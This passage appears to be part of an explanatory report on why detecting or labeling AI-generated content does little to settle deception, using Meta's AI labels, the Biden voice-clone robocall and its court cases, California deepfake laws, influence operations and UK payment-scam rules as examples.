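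Meta's label originally read "Made with AI," and photographers soon found it on their own pictures. The photography site PetaPixel found that using Photoshop's generative fill tool on a "tiny speck" was enough to trigger the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. The marker was accurate, but viewers could easily take "Made with AI" to mean that no camera had been involved, even if a wedding photographer had only removed a speck of dust from a veil.

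Meta conceded that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations" and changed the wording to "AI info," which users could click for an explanation. Its case study for Partnership on AI, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, says the labeling of minor edits had surprised many creators. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes 'Made with AI' Label to 'AI Info' After Widespread Backlash* (2024) pointed out that Meta had illustrated the change with what looked like fully AI-generated pictures, which nobody had complained about, and that the system would still seem to punish Photoshop users more than people who generate entire images. That can happen because Photoshop records its AI edits, while a wholly synthetic picture may carry no marker.

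According to Meta's help page, using AI to change an image's size or color may leave a signal in the file. Meta has now moved the label for AI-modified content out of plain view and into the post's options menu. This helps the wedding photographer, but it may equally help someone who uses an AI editing tool to add a drink to a politician's hand in a real photograph, because the system still sorts images by how much AI was involved.

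Much depends on whether users open the explanation. Meta published these figures for 1–29 October 2024, in which an "action" means that somebody clicked on the label or otherwise used it:

| App | Label views | Label actions | Views per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | over 380 billion | over 26 million | about 14,600 |
| Instagram | over 1 trillion | over 60 million | about 16,700 |
| Threads | over 150 million | over 480,000 | about 310 |

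On the two large apps, users took about one action for every 16,000 views of the label. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on a screen, so many users probably never noticed it, and those who already knew what it meant had no reason to click. But in nearly all the views without an action, a user could have learned at most that AI had played some part in the post.

In 2025, the Board decided a case about a recording in which two politicians seemed to discuss rigging an election in Iraqi Kurdistan. It found that the recording was probably manipulated, told Meta to label it, and criticized the company for not labeling every copy. The Board had already asked Meta to label consistently in the Biden case. Someone who sees a label on one copy of a fake and none on another may well conclude that the second is real.

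### What an AI label does to belief

A label could still be useful if it made people more skeptical of false posts without changing their trust in true ones. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in two experiments, published in 2024, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI, and varied the labels independently of who had written the headlines.

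Participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline "false." Because the "AI-generated" label lowers belief in true and false headlines alike, it does little to help people tell them apart.

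The researchers traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the whole headline without human supervision. Photographers had complained about the same misunderstanding. A more specific label might reduce the confusion, though a headline experiment can't show how people would react to labels on video in a busy feed.

Germani and Spitale, who criticize treating AI labels as a guide to truth, also worry about content that has no label. People who get used to seeing labels on synthetic material may assume that everything else is authentic. If so, Meta's system would have made the looped Biden clip more credible. Germani and Spitale would prefer creators to explain how they used AI and who checked the result. In their example, a newsroom uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarize documents and suggest headlines, and editors then rewrite and check everything. Explaining that process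 to readers would take a sentence or two, which is more than a two-word label allows.

### The call before the primary

On the Sunday evening before New Hampshire's presidential primary on Tuesday, 23 January 2024, thousands of people received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. It described Republican efforts to get Democrats into the Republican primary as "a bunch of malarkey," a favorite phrase of his, and told voters to save their vote for November: "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." In fact, people who vote in a primary can also vote in the general election.

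Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. He paid an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, $150 to produce the voice with ElevenLabs software. Kramer then sent the recording to a calling firm, Voice Broadcasting, with a list of likely Democratic voters. The fullest account is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) issued by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services.

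Kramer also chose the number that would appear on voters' phones. It belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden, whose name was not on the primary ballot. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. By 7:12 that evening, Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls, and the former party chair was getting calls at dinner from people who wanted to be taken off the list.

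The White House confirmed the next day that Biden hadn't made the recording, and Pindrop, an audio security company, later identified ElevenLabs' software as the source. But to find out who was responsible, investigators had to follow the calls. An industry group traced many of them to Lingo Telecom, the company that had put them on the phone network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, and Life Corporation identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. Emails and text messages then showed what Kramer had ordered and when.

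Kramer publicly accepted responsibility on 26 February, three days after the magician told reporters about the job. He said he had wanted to draw attention to the danger of AI in politics. At his trial he testified that clients kept calling him about using AI in campaigns, that the lack of regulation worried him, and that he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it. "This is going to be my one good deed this year," he recalled thinking (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

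Some of the evidence fits this explanation badly. The morning after the calls, Kramer sent the magician a news story about them with the message "shhhhhhh." The magician said Kramer had asked him to delete their emails. A public warning has to be secret until it goes out, but it is harder to see why Kramer waited five weeks to explain the calls, especially while they were in the news. He had also done paid work for Dean Phillips's campaign against Biden, though he said the campaign knew nothing about the calls.

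Even if Kramer was sincere about wanting stricter rules on AI, he could still have intended to deceive voters, since a fake that fooled nobody would have made a poor warning. The recording is the same whether he was trying to protect elections, disrupt one or do both.

### The criminal trial

In May 2024 the state charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, a pair for each of 13 voters who had received the call. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's announcement, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), quotes both laws, and neither mentions AI. The first prohibits using deceptive or misleading information in a knowing attempt to prevent or deter someone from voting. The second applies to anyone who places a phone call and, during it, "falsely represents himself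 or herself as a candidate for office."

Kramer did not deny organizing the calls. He argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll, Ramer reports. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee had taken away New Hampshire's traditional early place in the primary calendar, and it had threatened for a time not to seat the state's delegates at the party convention. On the impersonation charges, the defense said the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

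In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of all the charges, 11 of each kind. He could have faced decades in prison. Juries don't give reasons for a not guilty verdict, though Ramer wrote that these jurors "apparently agreed" with the defense. They might have doubted that the law covered this primary or that Kramer meant to keep anyone from voting, or had different doubts about the two kinds of charge. Better evidence about the voice would not have helped the prosecution on any of these points, because Kramer had already admitted what a detector could show.

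### Other laws, other results

The FCC had fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using a borrowed phone number. The fine was issued under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which prohibits knowingly sending misleading caller ID information to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The law firm Cooley's analysis, *FCC proposes big fines for robocall violations* (2024), noted that the AI voice was not the basis for the fine, which the FCC had proposed that May.

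The voice did help to show intent. The FCC treated the imitation of Biden, down to his catchphrase, as evidence that Kramer wanted voters to believe a false message. It did not have to show that anyone had believed it, because the Act requires only an intent to defraud, not a successful fraud. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious:

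3,000 × $1,000 × 2 = $6,000,000

One commissioner dissented. Kramer never formally answered the accusation and later told the Associated Press he would not pay. Lingo, the company that put the calls on the network, settled for $1 million.

The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters also sued Kramer and the companies that carried the calls, bringing four claims under two federal and two state laws. In a *Consent Judgment* (2025), Life and Voice Broadcasting acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters." Kramer never appeared in court, and the judge entered a default judgment against him on all four claims in late 2025. According to the League, the judgment also permanently bars him from sending misleading political robocalls made with AI.

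| Law | What it prohibits | Result for Kramer |
|---|---|---|
| State voter suppression law | Knowingly trying to deter someone from voting by deceptive means | Acquitted |
| State candidate impersonation law | Falsely claiming to be a candidate during a call one places | Acquitted |
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or harm | $6 million fine |
| Voting Rights Act | Intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or trying to | Default judgment |
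| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Calling homes with an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent | Default judgment |
| State law on recorded political messages | Leaving out who sent the message and who paid for it | Default judgment |
| State law on the origin of political calls | Knowingly misrepresenting where a call comes from | Default judgment |

Small changes to the scheme would have changed only some of these results. If Kramer had displayed his own phone number, the FCC would have had no caller ID case. If the fake Biden had urged people to vote on Tuesday, nobody could have accused Kramer of suppressing votes, but he would still have misrepresented where the call came from. Using a human impressionist instead of AI would have changed very little, since none of the seven laws applies only to AI. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that the restriction on artificial voices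 covers AI, but that restriction applies equally to recordings of people.

The civil judgment does not show that the jury was wrong. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), in which a magistrate judge advised the court to rule for the plaintiffs, explains that the acquittal did not prevent such a ruling because the civil claims involved different laws and a lower standard of proof. A criminal jury must find guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, whereas a civil plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not.

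Kramer had defaulted, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true without requiring proof even to that standard. The magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens may sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, a point other courts have disputed. The case could have ended differently if Kramer had contested it.

All three voters realized the call was fake and went on to vote. They could still win because the Voting Rights Act covers attempts, and because the phone and election laws set fixed damages. The magistrate judge recommended $7,500 for each of them. This was $500 under the federal phone law plus $2,000 under the two state laws, with the $2,500 total tripled because Kramer had acted knowingly. The three voters' experience doesn't show how many other people stayed home.

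### Why satire is a problem for deepfake laws

After the robocall, lawmakers in California tried to target the fakes themselves with a law called AB 2839. It prohibited "materially deceptive" election content, meaning audio or video that someone had intentionally created or altered digitally and that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It covered, for example, a fake video of a candidate saying something she never said, if the video was reasonably likely to harm her reputation or her electoral chances. The definition did not require AI, so it avoided the mistake the Oversight Board had found in Meta's old rule.

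Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan," used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a parody of a campaign advertisement. He, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist challenged California's AB 2839. On 29 August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that the law violated the constitutional right to free speech.

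California argued that the law did not threaten the plaintiffs because their humor did not pretend to be an authentic record. But the state had earlier told the same court that a voter might have thought the Harris parody was real. Parody imitates its target, so a skillful one will probably fool somebody, and the law could apply even if nobody was fooled. A test based only on how authentic a video seems can therefore catch skillful parodies while missing clumsy ones.

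The law allowed satire that carried a notice saying the content had been manipulated. The notice had to be so large that it would have filled the whole screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke," and even a smaller notice would have told the audience in advance that the speaker was not really Harris.

In his ruling, Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and he cited the Biden robocall as an example of the threat. But he objected to how far the law reached beyond such cases. It punished speech that was merely likely to do harm, and it penalized fakes that made a candidate look bad but not those that made her look good. Almost anyone who received a prohibited video could sue, including people it had not hurt.

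The court suggested narrower laws, such as one limited to false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or one limited to provably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Either law would allow Kohls's parody and could apply to a lie that a person typed by hand.

It is less clear that they would catch Kramer. The three voters who sued him all voted, so a law that required actual interference would apply only if the calls had interfered with someone else's vote. On false statements about voting, the FCC understood the script to mean that people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, but Kramer could have replied that "save your vote" was only an opinion about a primary that didn't matter. A narrower law protects more satire but also makes it easier for a careful deceiver to avoid liability.

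Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported that Mendez struck down a companion law, AB 2655, in the same month. The law would have made large platforms block deceptive content about candidates. He held that it conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so that decision did not depend on satire. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that California asked an appeals court in January 2026 to revive AB 2655.

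### The case for labeling origin anyway

Viewers may have good reasons to want to know that a voice or picture is synthetic, even when nobody means any harm. Suppose a candidate loses her voice to illness and authorizes a clone to read speeches she has written. She deceives nobody about her policies. But a voter who listens partly to judge how she sounds under pressure would want to know that software was speaking, much as some of Deezer's users want to know whether a person is singing.

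Origin labels also spare a platform from judging people's motives or deciding which political claims are true. That is a considerable advantage for Meta, which labeled more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook in one month. The Oversight Board itself preferred labels to removal in most cases. Disclosure can also defeat deception that depends on impersonation. If the robocall had begun by saying that an AI was imitating Biden, few listeners would have thought the president was telling them to stay home.

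The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form, with exceptions for standard editing and for changes that don't substantially alter the original. The photographers would have had less to complain about if Meta's labels had made the same exceptions. Since 2 August 2026, people who use AI professionally to make a deepfake have also had to disclose that it is artificial. For evident satire or fiction, they may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which is less intrusive than California's full-screen notice.

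This duty does not depend on intent. A consultant who sent European voters an undisclosed clone of a politician's voice would break the rule whether he wanted to suppress votes or warn the public about AI, and proof that AI made the voice would be a large part of the evidence. But the Act's definition of a deepfake covers only content generated or manipulated with AI, so a human impressionist who read Kramer's script would have no duty to disclose under the Act, and neither would an editor who looped seven seconds of real footage by hand.

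## Influence operations and spam networks

Steve Kramer's robocall combined a fake voice with a misleading message, but a political deception can also consist of accurate posts if the people behind them are not who they claim to be. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, to Americans. Meta attributed the network to a Russian state-linked organization and a public relations firm. Checking the articles for AI text or errors would not have exposed the false identities behind the accounts promoting them.

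Investigators call this a covert influence operation, meaning an attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is doing it.

### Actors, behavior and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (Camille François, 2019) divides online disinformation into manipulative actors, deceptive behavior and harmful content. If fifty accounts post that a town's tap water is unsafe, an investigator can ask who operates the accounts, whether the operators misrepresent who they are, and whether the water is unsafe.

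According to a summary by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, public debate in the United States at the time was mostly about actors, governments concentrated on content, and technology companies had invested in finding coordinated behavior. The companies had practical reasons to focus on behavior. A platform can see logins and posting times, but the person at the keyboard may be a contractor who doesn't know the client. Removing content for being false is also risky, because much of what people call fake news may be legally protected speech. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reports that, for this reason, the transatlantic working group that published François's paper urged policymakers to focus on actors and behavior.

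François partly described what companies were already doing. Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (October 2019) that the company had taken down more than 50 networks in the previous year. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) later added degree (how far an operation spreads) and effect (what difference it makes) to the framework.

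### Meta's rule

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy prohibits people from using inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups to deceive others about the identity or origin of whoever they represent. Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is a particularly sophisticated form in which false identities are central and operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic. The policy applies whatever the posts say. Meta lists CIB among the violations for which it needs "additional information and/or context," so a post alone is not enough to establish that CIB has occurred.

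| Element | What Meta looks for | Evidence from its 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | The same person or people control several accounts | Dormant Pages that changed their names simultaneously; identical messages from different accounts in quick succession |
| False identity | Operators mislead others about who or where they are | People in Iran posing as students and designers in American cities |
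| Concealment | Operators try to avoid detection or seem authentic | Connections through other countries; separate devices for each brand; AI-generated people |

The Iranian operators in the second row ran 4 Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, which posted about American politics. About 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. An American student could have posted the same memes under her own name without breaking the rule.

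An earlier version of Meta's policy defined coordinated inauthentic behavior as behavior by people who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate." The current definition leaves this out, so Meta no longer has to decide whether a network is mainly political, but it still has to infer a goal of deceiving people. The published policy sets no minimum number of accounts and no standard of proof.

Every CIB network in the 2026 report used generative AI in some form that Meta could identify, but AI use is a weak clue when such networks are rare. Suppose one Page in 10,000 belongs to a covert network and 20% of honest Pages use AI. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so an AI flag raises the chance that a Page belongs to a network from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

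Meta says it found the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and analysis of their connections, and concludes that these methods still work against operators who use AI. The evidence for this is limited because Meta can count only the networks it caught, and it found one of those after a tip from OpenAI.

### The International Burke Institute

The tip concerned the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. Its website listed well-known scholars and published a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (25 August 2026) describes how a group of ChatGPT users promoted the IBI.

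The users wrote their prompts in Russian, asked for comments mostly in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The comments appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. Some came from accounts with the institute's name and logo, and others from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people but posted little except links to its articles. One user also produced German posts for a Telegram channel that criticized Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

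The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the institute's site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The site credited a paper on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science. If people wrote the originals, a perfect AI detector would have correctly classified the copies as human-written, whereas comparing them with the originals exposed the deception.

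Knowing that the posts came from AI was useful in this case because OpenAI, unlike a detector, could use its records to link posts by seemingly unrelated people on five platforms to the same group of ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI's report mixes things that outsiders can check with conclusions that they must largely take on trust:

| Claim | Basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| The site copied 34 of 36 sampled articles | Published originals | Anyone with the sample can check |
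| The site listed experts without their agreement | The experts' own statements | Confirmed for at least three |
| The ChatGPT users wrote in Russian and hid their location | OpenAI's records | Observed by OpenAI, but not public |
| The users were in Russia | OpenAI's assessment | "Very likely," according to OpenAI |
| People in Israel knowingly took part | Traces of a few real people who may have represented the institute | OpenAI could not determine their role |
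| The Russian government ordered the campaign | Neither OpenAI nor Meta presents evidence of this | Not established |

The three experts are current or former members of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Jessica Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that they had never heard of the institute, and that UNICEF denied the site's claim that it was a partner. Meta also found links to people in Russia, which supports OpenAI's assessment. But Meta's investigation began with OpenAI's information, so the two findings are not fully independent.

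The institute rejected the accusation. The Jerusalem Post quotes it as saying that it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work "with full source attribution." The food scientist's paper on migration contradicts at least the last claim.

Few people seem to have noticed the campaign. OpenAI reported low view counts for typical posts, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of the third level on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far such operations spread. Meta removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. About 200 accounts followed the Pages, and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts.

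The operators had spent around $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising, or at least $16 for each of those followers. Another network in Meta's report, which posed as local media in France and several African countries, spent about $21,400 and had some 190,000 followers, or about 11 cents per follower. Followers are a crude measure, because advertisements also reach people who never follow a Page, and some followers may be fake. But the comparison suggests that the Burke campaign was bad at finding an audience.

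It paid in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Quetzales are an odd currency for an Israeli institute addressing mainly French readers, which is a good reason to ask who was paying. Meta doesn't say whether it found out.

In October OpenAI reported a Russian operation whose operators appeared to control a "Social Research Center" through an invented person and had recruited staff in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the center's published research was the staff's own work and that, in OpenAI's view, they "conducted research tasks in good faith." Their good faith did not make the center honest, because the operators apparently hid their role from both staff and readers.

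The same operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the operation at level five, the highest rating it had given a campaign it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators had mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors that readers never saw. An AI detector applied to the campaign's public posts would have missed OpenAI's main source of evidence.

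### Following the money

A political campaign can lose money for years if its sponsor is willing to pay, but commercial spam has to make a profit. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues used this constraint to look for a weak point in the spam business.

Researchers collected three months of spam and followed its links to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. For each shop, they identified the companies that had registered its web address and hosted its pages. Then they placed more than 100 orders and traced which banks received the payments. A single purchase could involve businesses in several countries. For one order, the checkout page came from a server in Turkey, according to Boing Boing (2011).

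Spammers could choose among many web hosts and sellers of web addresses, but only three banks handled payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. One of them, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60% of the researchers' own purchases, according to the project's page at ICIR, a research institute in Berkeley. A spammer can replace a lost web address in minutes, but finding a new bank willing to process card payments takes much longer. The researchers therefore suggested that Western banks refuse certain payments to the few banks that served spammers, which would work however the emails were written.

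Meta's 2026 report describes a scheme that banks may find harder to stop. A network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages filled Facebook groups with AI-generated pictures, celebrity bait and emotional posts about religion or politics. When people responded, the fraudsters told them they had won a prize, moved the conversation off Facebook, and asked for personal details and a fee. Victims paid with gift cards, which they could buy in ordinary shops, so the fraudsters did not need a bank to process card payments.

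Plenty of people post AI pictures of saints because they like them, so the images were poor evidence of fraud. Meta found coded strings in the captions, which it believes the operators used to track their campaigns, much as advertisers do. A small number of devices also controlled a disproportionate number of accounts. The operators presented the accounts as based in many countries, but Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. As with Michael Smith's fake music streams, the way the activity earns money explains why people do it.

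In another case, Meta disabled about 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing, so a content detector would have had almost nothing to examine. Their Hindi names appeared to be automatically generated, and some were unpronounceable strings of consonants. Their registration data also differed from that of ordinary new users. Meta thinks the creators were storing the accounts until they looked old enough to use or sell to scammers. This is plausible, but it is an inference about accounts that had not yet done much.

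### Google's rule on mass-produced pages

Other spammers earn money by getting pages into search results. Google Search used to prohibit spammy "automatically-generated content," meaning text that a program had produced mainly to manipulate search rankings, without adding enough value. In March 2024 Google replaced that rule with one against "scaled content abuse," which covers anyone who produces many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, whether AI, people or both do the work.

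If a website used low-paid writers to produce 5,000 nearly identical pages, each claiming to reveal the best kettle for a different town, the old rule on automatic text would not have applied, but the new rule would. A perfect AI detector could have proved one part of a violation under the old rule, but it can't prove any part under the new one, which applies whether people or software wrote the pages.

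Neither rule prohibited automation itself. A railway company might automatically create a page of train times for each of its 5,000 stations, and travelers would find them useful. To tell the two sites apart, Google has to judge whether the pages are useful and infer why somebody made them. This is harder than detecting AI text, but penalizing AI text itself would now affect about a quarter of the web.

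AI still matters to enforcement because it makes mass production cheap. At $5 a page, the kettle site would have cost $25,000 to write by hand. It is therefore reasonable to look more closely at a new site that suddenly publishes many AI pages.

### Activists and fans also coordinate

Rules about coordination could easily catch people who are simply organized. If a thousand fans of a singer agree to post the same birthday message at 8 p.m., their identical words and timing will look much like the work of a bot network. Under Meta's rule, they are doing nothing wrong as long as each uses her own account and is open about who she is. But one fan who posts the message from a thousand accounts under invented names would be running an inauthentic network, even if she typed every message herself.

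Similarly, two OpenAI investigators said at an OpenAI forum event that they look for deception and hidden coordination rather than trying to suppress legitimate debate. Meta also says that when operators infiltrate a genuine community, it may remove the operators and leave the other members alone.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. According to its report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, one group had generated comments claiming that AI data centers were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI has a stake in the debate because it has sought funding to build data centers, but also that its report did not blame foreign propaganda for the opposition. A platform that treated the complaint itself as a sign of Chinese influence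 would have silenced real opponents along with the fake ones.

Real people using their own names can still coordinate to abuse others, for example by harassing somebody as a group or by filing mass complaints to get an opponent's account removed. Meta treats these as separate violations. In one earlier quarter, it took down a network in India for group harassment, known as brigading, and another in Indonesia for mass reporting, according to ITPro's *Meta clamps down on South Asian cyber espionage operations involving Facebook*.

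In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher (2020) acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior. Suppose a campaign pays 200 supporters to post its script from their own accounts without mentioning the money. The supporters are real people, but readers may think their posts are spontaneous. An older version of Meta's policy expressly prohibited misleading people about the source of content. The current wording covers the identity or origin of an audience, or of the entity an account represents, and it is less clear whether that includes these supporters.

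Protecting dissidents is even harder. A woman in an authoritarian country might run three protest Pages under false names and disguise her location to avoid arrest. Login records could show that one person controls all three Pages, but not whether she is deceiving her readers or hiding from the police.

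## Authorized payment scams: the real customer, deceived

A bank can know who sent a payment and still not know whether to let it through. In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, a criminal tricks a bank's real customer into sending money from her own account. Michael Smith needed invented names for his streaming fraud, but here the name, password and face are all the customer's own. A detector of automated traffic would correctly classify her as human. Even if a chatbot wrote the criminal's messages, the bank can't see them because they are on the customer's phone.

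Suppose £2,000 goes from a teacher's bank account to an account she has never paid before. In an account takeover, a thief with her login details sends it without her knowledge. In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, she sends it herself because a fake landlord has tricked her into paying a deposit on a flat that doesn't exist. In first-party fraud, she sends it to her brother, then tells the bank that a fake landlord tricked her and asks for a refund.

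| | Who gave the instruction | Who believed the lie | What perfect identification of the sender shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account takeover | A thief | The bank | The fraud |
| APP scam | The customer | The customer | Only that she sent the money |
| First-party fraud | The customer | The bank, afterwards | Only that she sent the money |

Perfect identification would stop the thief and expose a customer who falsely denied making a payment. It couldn't show whether the teacher's story about the landlord is true, because everyone agrees that she sent the money.

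In 2025, unauthorized fraud, which includes account takeovers and stolen cards, cost £703.4 million over 3.8 million cases, or about £184 each, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). APP scams cost £576.4 million over 248,070 cases, or about £2,300 each. Criminals often trick customers into revealing a one-time passcode and then use it themselves, which still counts as unauthorized fraud.

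Identifying the recipient doesn't show whether a payment is legitimate either. Banks can check that the name on the receiving account matches the name the customer typed, which may expose a criminal posing as her solicitor. But about three-quarters of APP losses in 2025 (£437 million) came from scams in which the money typically reaches the person the victim meant to pay, such as a seller who never intends to deliver.

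### Philipp v Barclays

In February 2018 a caller who claimed to work for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, told Dr Robin Philipp about a fraud at a firm that held much of his savings. Over several calls, he and his wife Fiona came to believe they had to move their money to "safe accounts." One call appeared to come from the National Crime Agency, and another from the mobile phone of a police officer who had visited to warn them about the scam.

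On 10 and 13 March, Mrs Philipp went to a Barclays branch with her husband and asked the bank to send £400,000 and then £300,000 to two companies in the United Arab Emirates. Before each transfer, the bank telephoned her and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead. Banks rarely have better evidence of who gave an instruction. The couple lost the £700,000, most of their life savings.

Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays had reasonable grounds to suspect a fraud and should therefore have refused to pay. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. Lord Leggatt wrote that, unless the contract provides otherwise, a bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's valid instruction promptly, however unwise or risky the payment.

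Her lawyers relied on earlier cases in which a dishonest agent, such as a company director, had used the company's account for his own benefit. A bank with reason to suspect this must check before paying. Lord Leggatt explained that the duty exists because a company does not authorize its director to steal from it. Although people can now delegate payments to AI agents that shop for them, Mrs Philipp had not delegated hers to anyone, so there was no doubt about her authority.

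The lawyers also argued that she had never intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt replied that a mistaken belief does not make an intention less real. She intended to send the money to those accounts, though she wouldn't have if the caller had told the truth. The fraud gave her a claim against the fraudster but did not cancel her instruction to the bank.

Mrs Philipp pointed to several warning signs: the size of the payments, their destination, and two payees she had never dealt with. The court answered that she had known all of this herself and still wanted to pay. It was asking what Barclays knew about these particular transfers that she did not, and Barclays knew nothing more than she did until the police contacted it on 16 March. A fraud analyst might object that she didn't know how often such payments turn out to be scams, but the court's question was about these transfers, not such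 payments in general.

Barclays then froze the account. On 19 March Mrs Philipp tried to send another £250,000, and the couple, still following the fraudster's directions, falsely told the bank that they would lose a contract if it didn't pay that day. The bank refused. Its terms allowed it to decline a payment it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, but did not require it to. Lord Leggatt noted that without that term, Mrs Philipp could potentially have sued if the refusal had cost her money.

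The court left open Mrs Philipp's claim that Barclays should have tried sooner to recall the money. She reported the fraud on 27 March, but the bank did not attempt a recall until 31 May. Whether banks have a duty to try to recover money in such cases came up again in the High Court in 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Further developments on the retrieval duty in the context of APP fraud* (2025).

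### Who pays for a scam now

Lord Leggatt wrote that regulators, government and Parliament should decide who bears such losses. Parliament had just passed a law on the subject, and the resulting rules took effect on 7 October 2024. Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the victim's bank must refund her, normally within five business days, and can recover half from the bank that received the money. Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters that, as of June 2026, the UK was the only country to require refunds for these scams.

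The rules protect individuals, charities and very small businesses. A bank need not refund more than £85,000 per claim, may deduct up to £100, and can reject a claim made more than 13 months after the last payment. If a victim loses £3,000 and her bank deducts £100, she gets back £2,900, and her bank and the receiving bank each pay £1,450. If her bank refunds the full £3,000, it pays the extra £100 itself.

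The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000. Open Banking Expo reported that only 411 of more than 250,000 cases in 2023 exceeded £85,000. The regulator expected the lower £85,000 limit to cover 99.8% of scams in full, but only 90% of their total value, so the remaining losses fall heavily on a few hundred people.

Two exceptions concern the customer's own conduct. One is first-party fraud, which Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) defines as falsely claiming to be a victim. If the teacher says a fake landlord deceived her, her bank can ask the receiving bank about the account that took the payment. Records might show that the account belongs to her brother, or that the £2,000 was sent straight back to her.

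The other exception is gross negligence. Under the rules, customers are supposed to heed specific warnings from their bank or the authorities, report a scam promptly, answer reasonable questions, and cooperate in reporting the scam to the police if the bank asks. A customer who fails to do one of these things loses her refund only if the bank proves a "significant degree of carelessness." The exception doesn't apply to people whose circumstances made them vulnerable to the scam, and neither does the £100 deduction.

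The mandatory scheme would not have covered the Philipps, because it excludes international payments. Even if it had, a bank might well have accused them of gross negligence, since the police had warned them before the first transfer. The consumer group Which? notes that the scheme also excludes transfers between accounts at the same bank. The regulator planned to open a consultation on its APP scam policies in December 2026.

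The scheme also excludes ordinary disputes with a supplier. If a builder takes a deposit, means to do the work and then goes bankrupt, the customer has lost money but nobody has scammed her. She may be entitled to a refund from her bank if he never meant to do the work. The payment looks the same in both cases, and her refund depends on the intent of the builder, who may not be the bank's customer.

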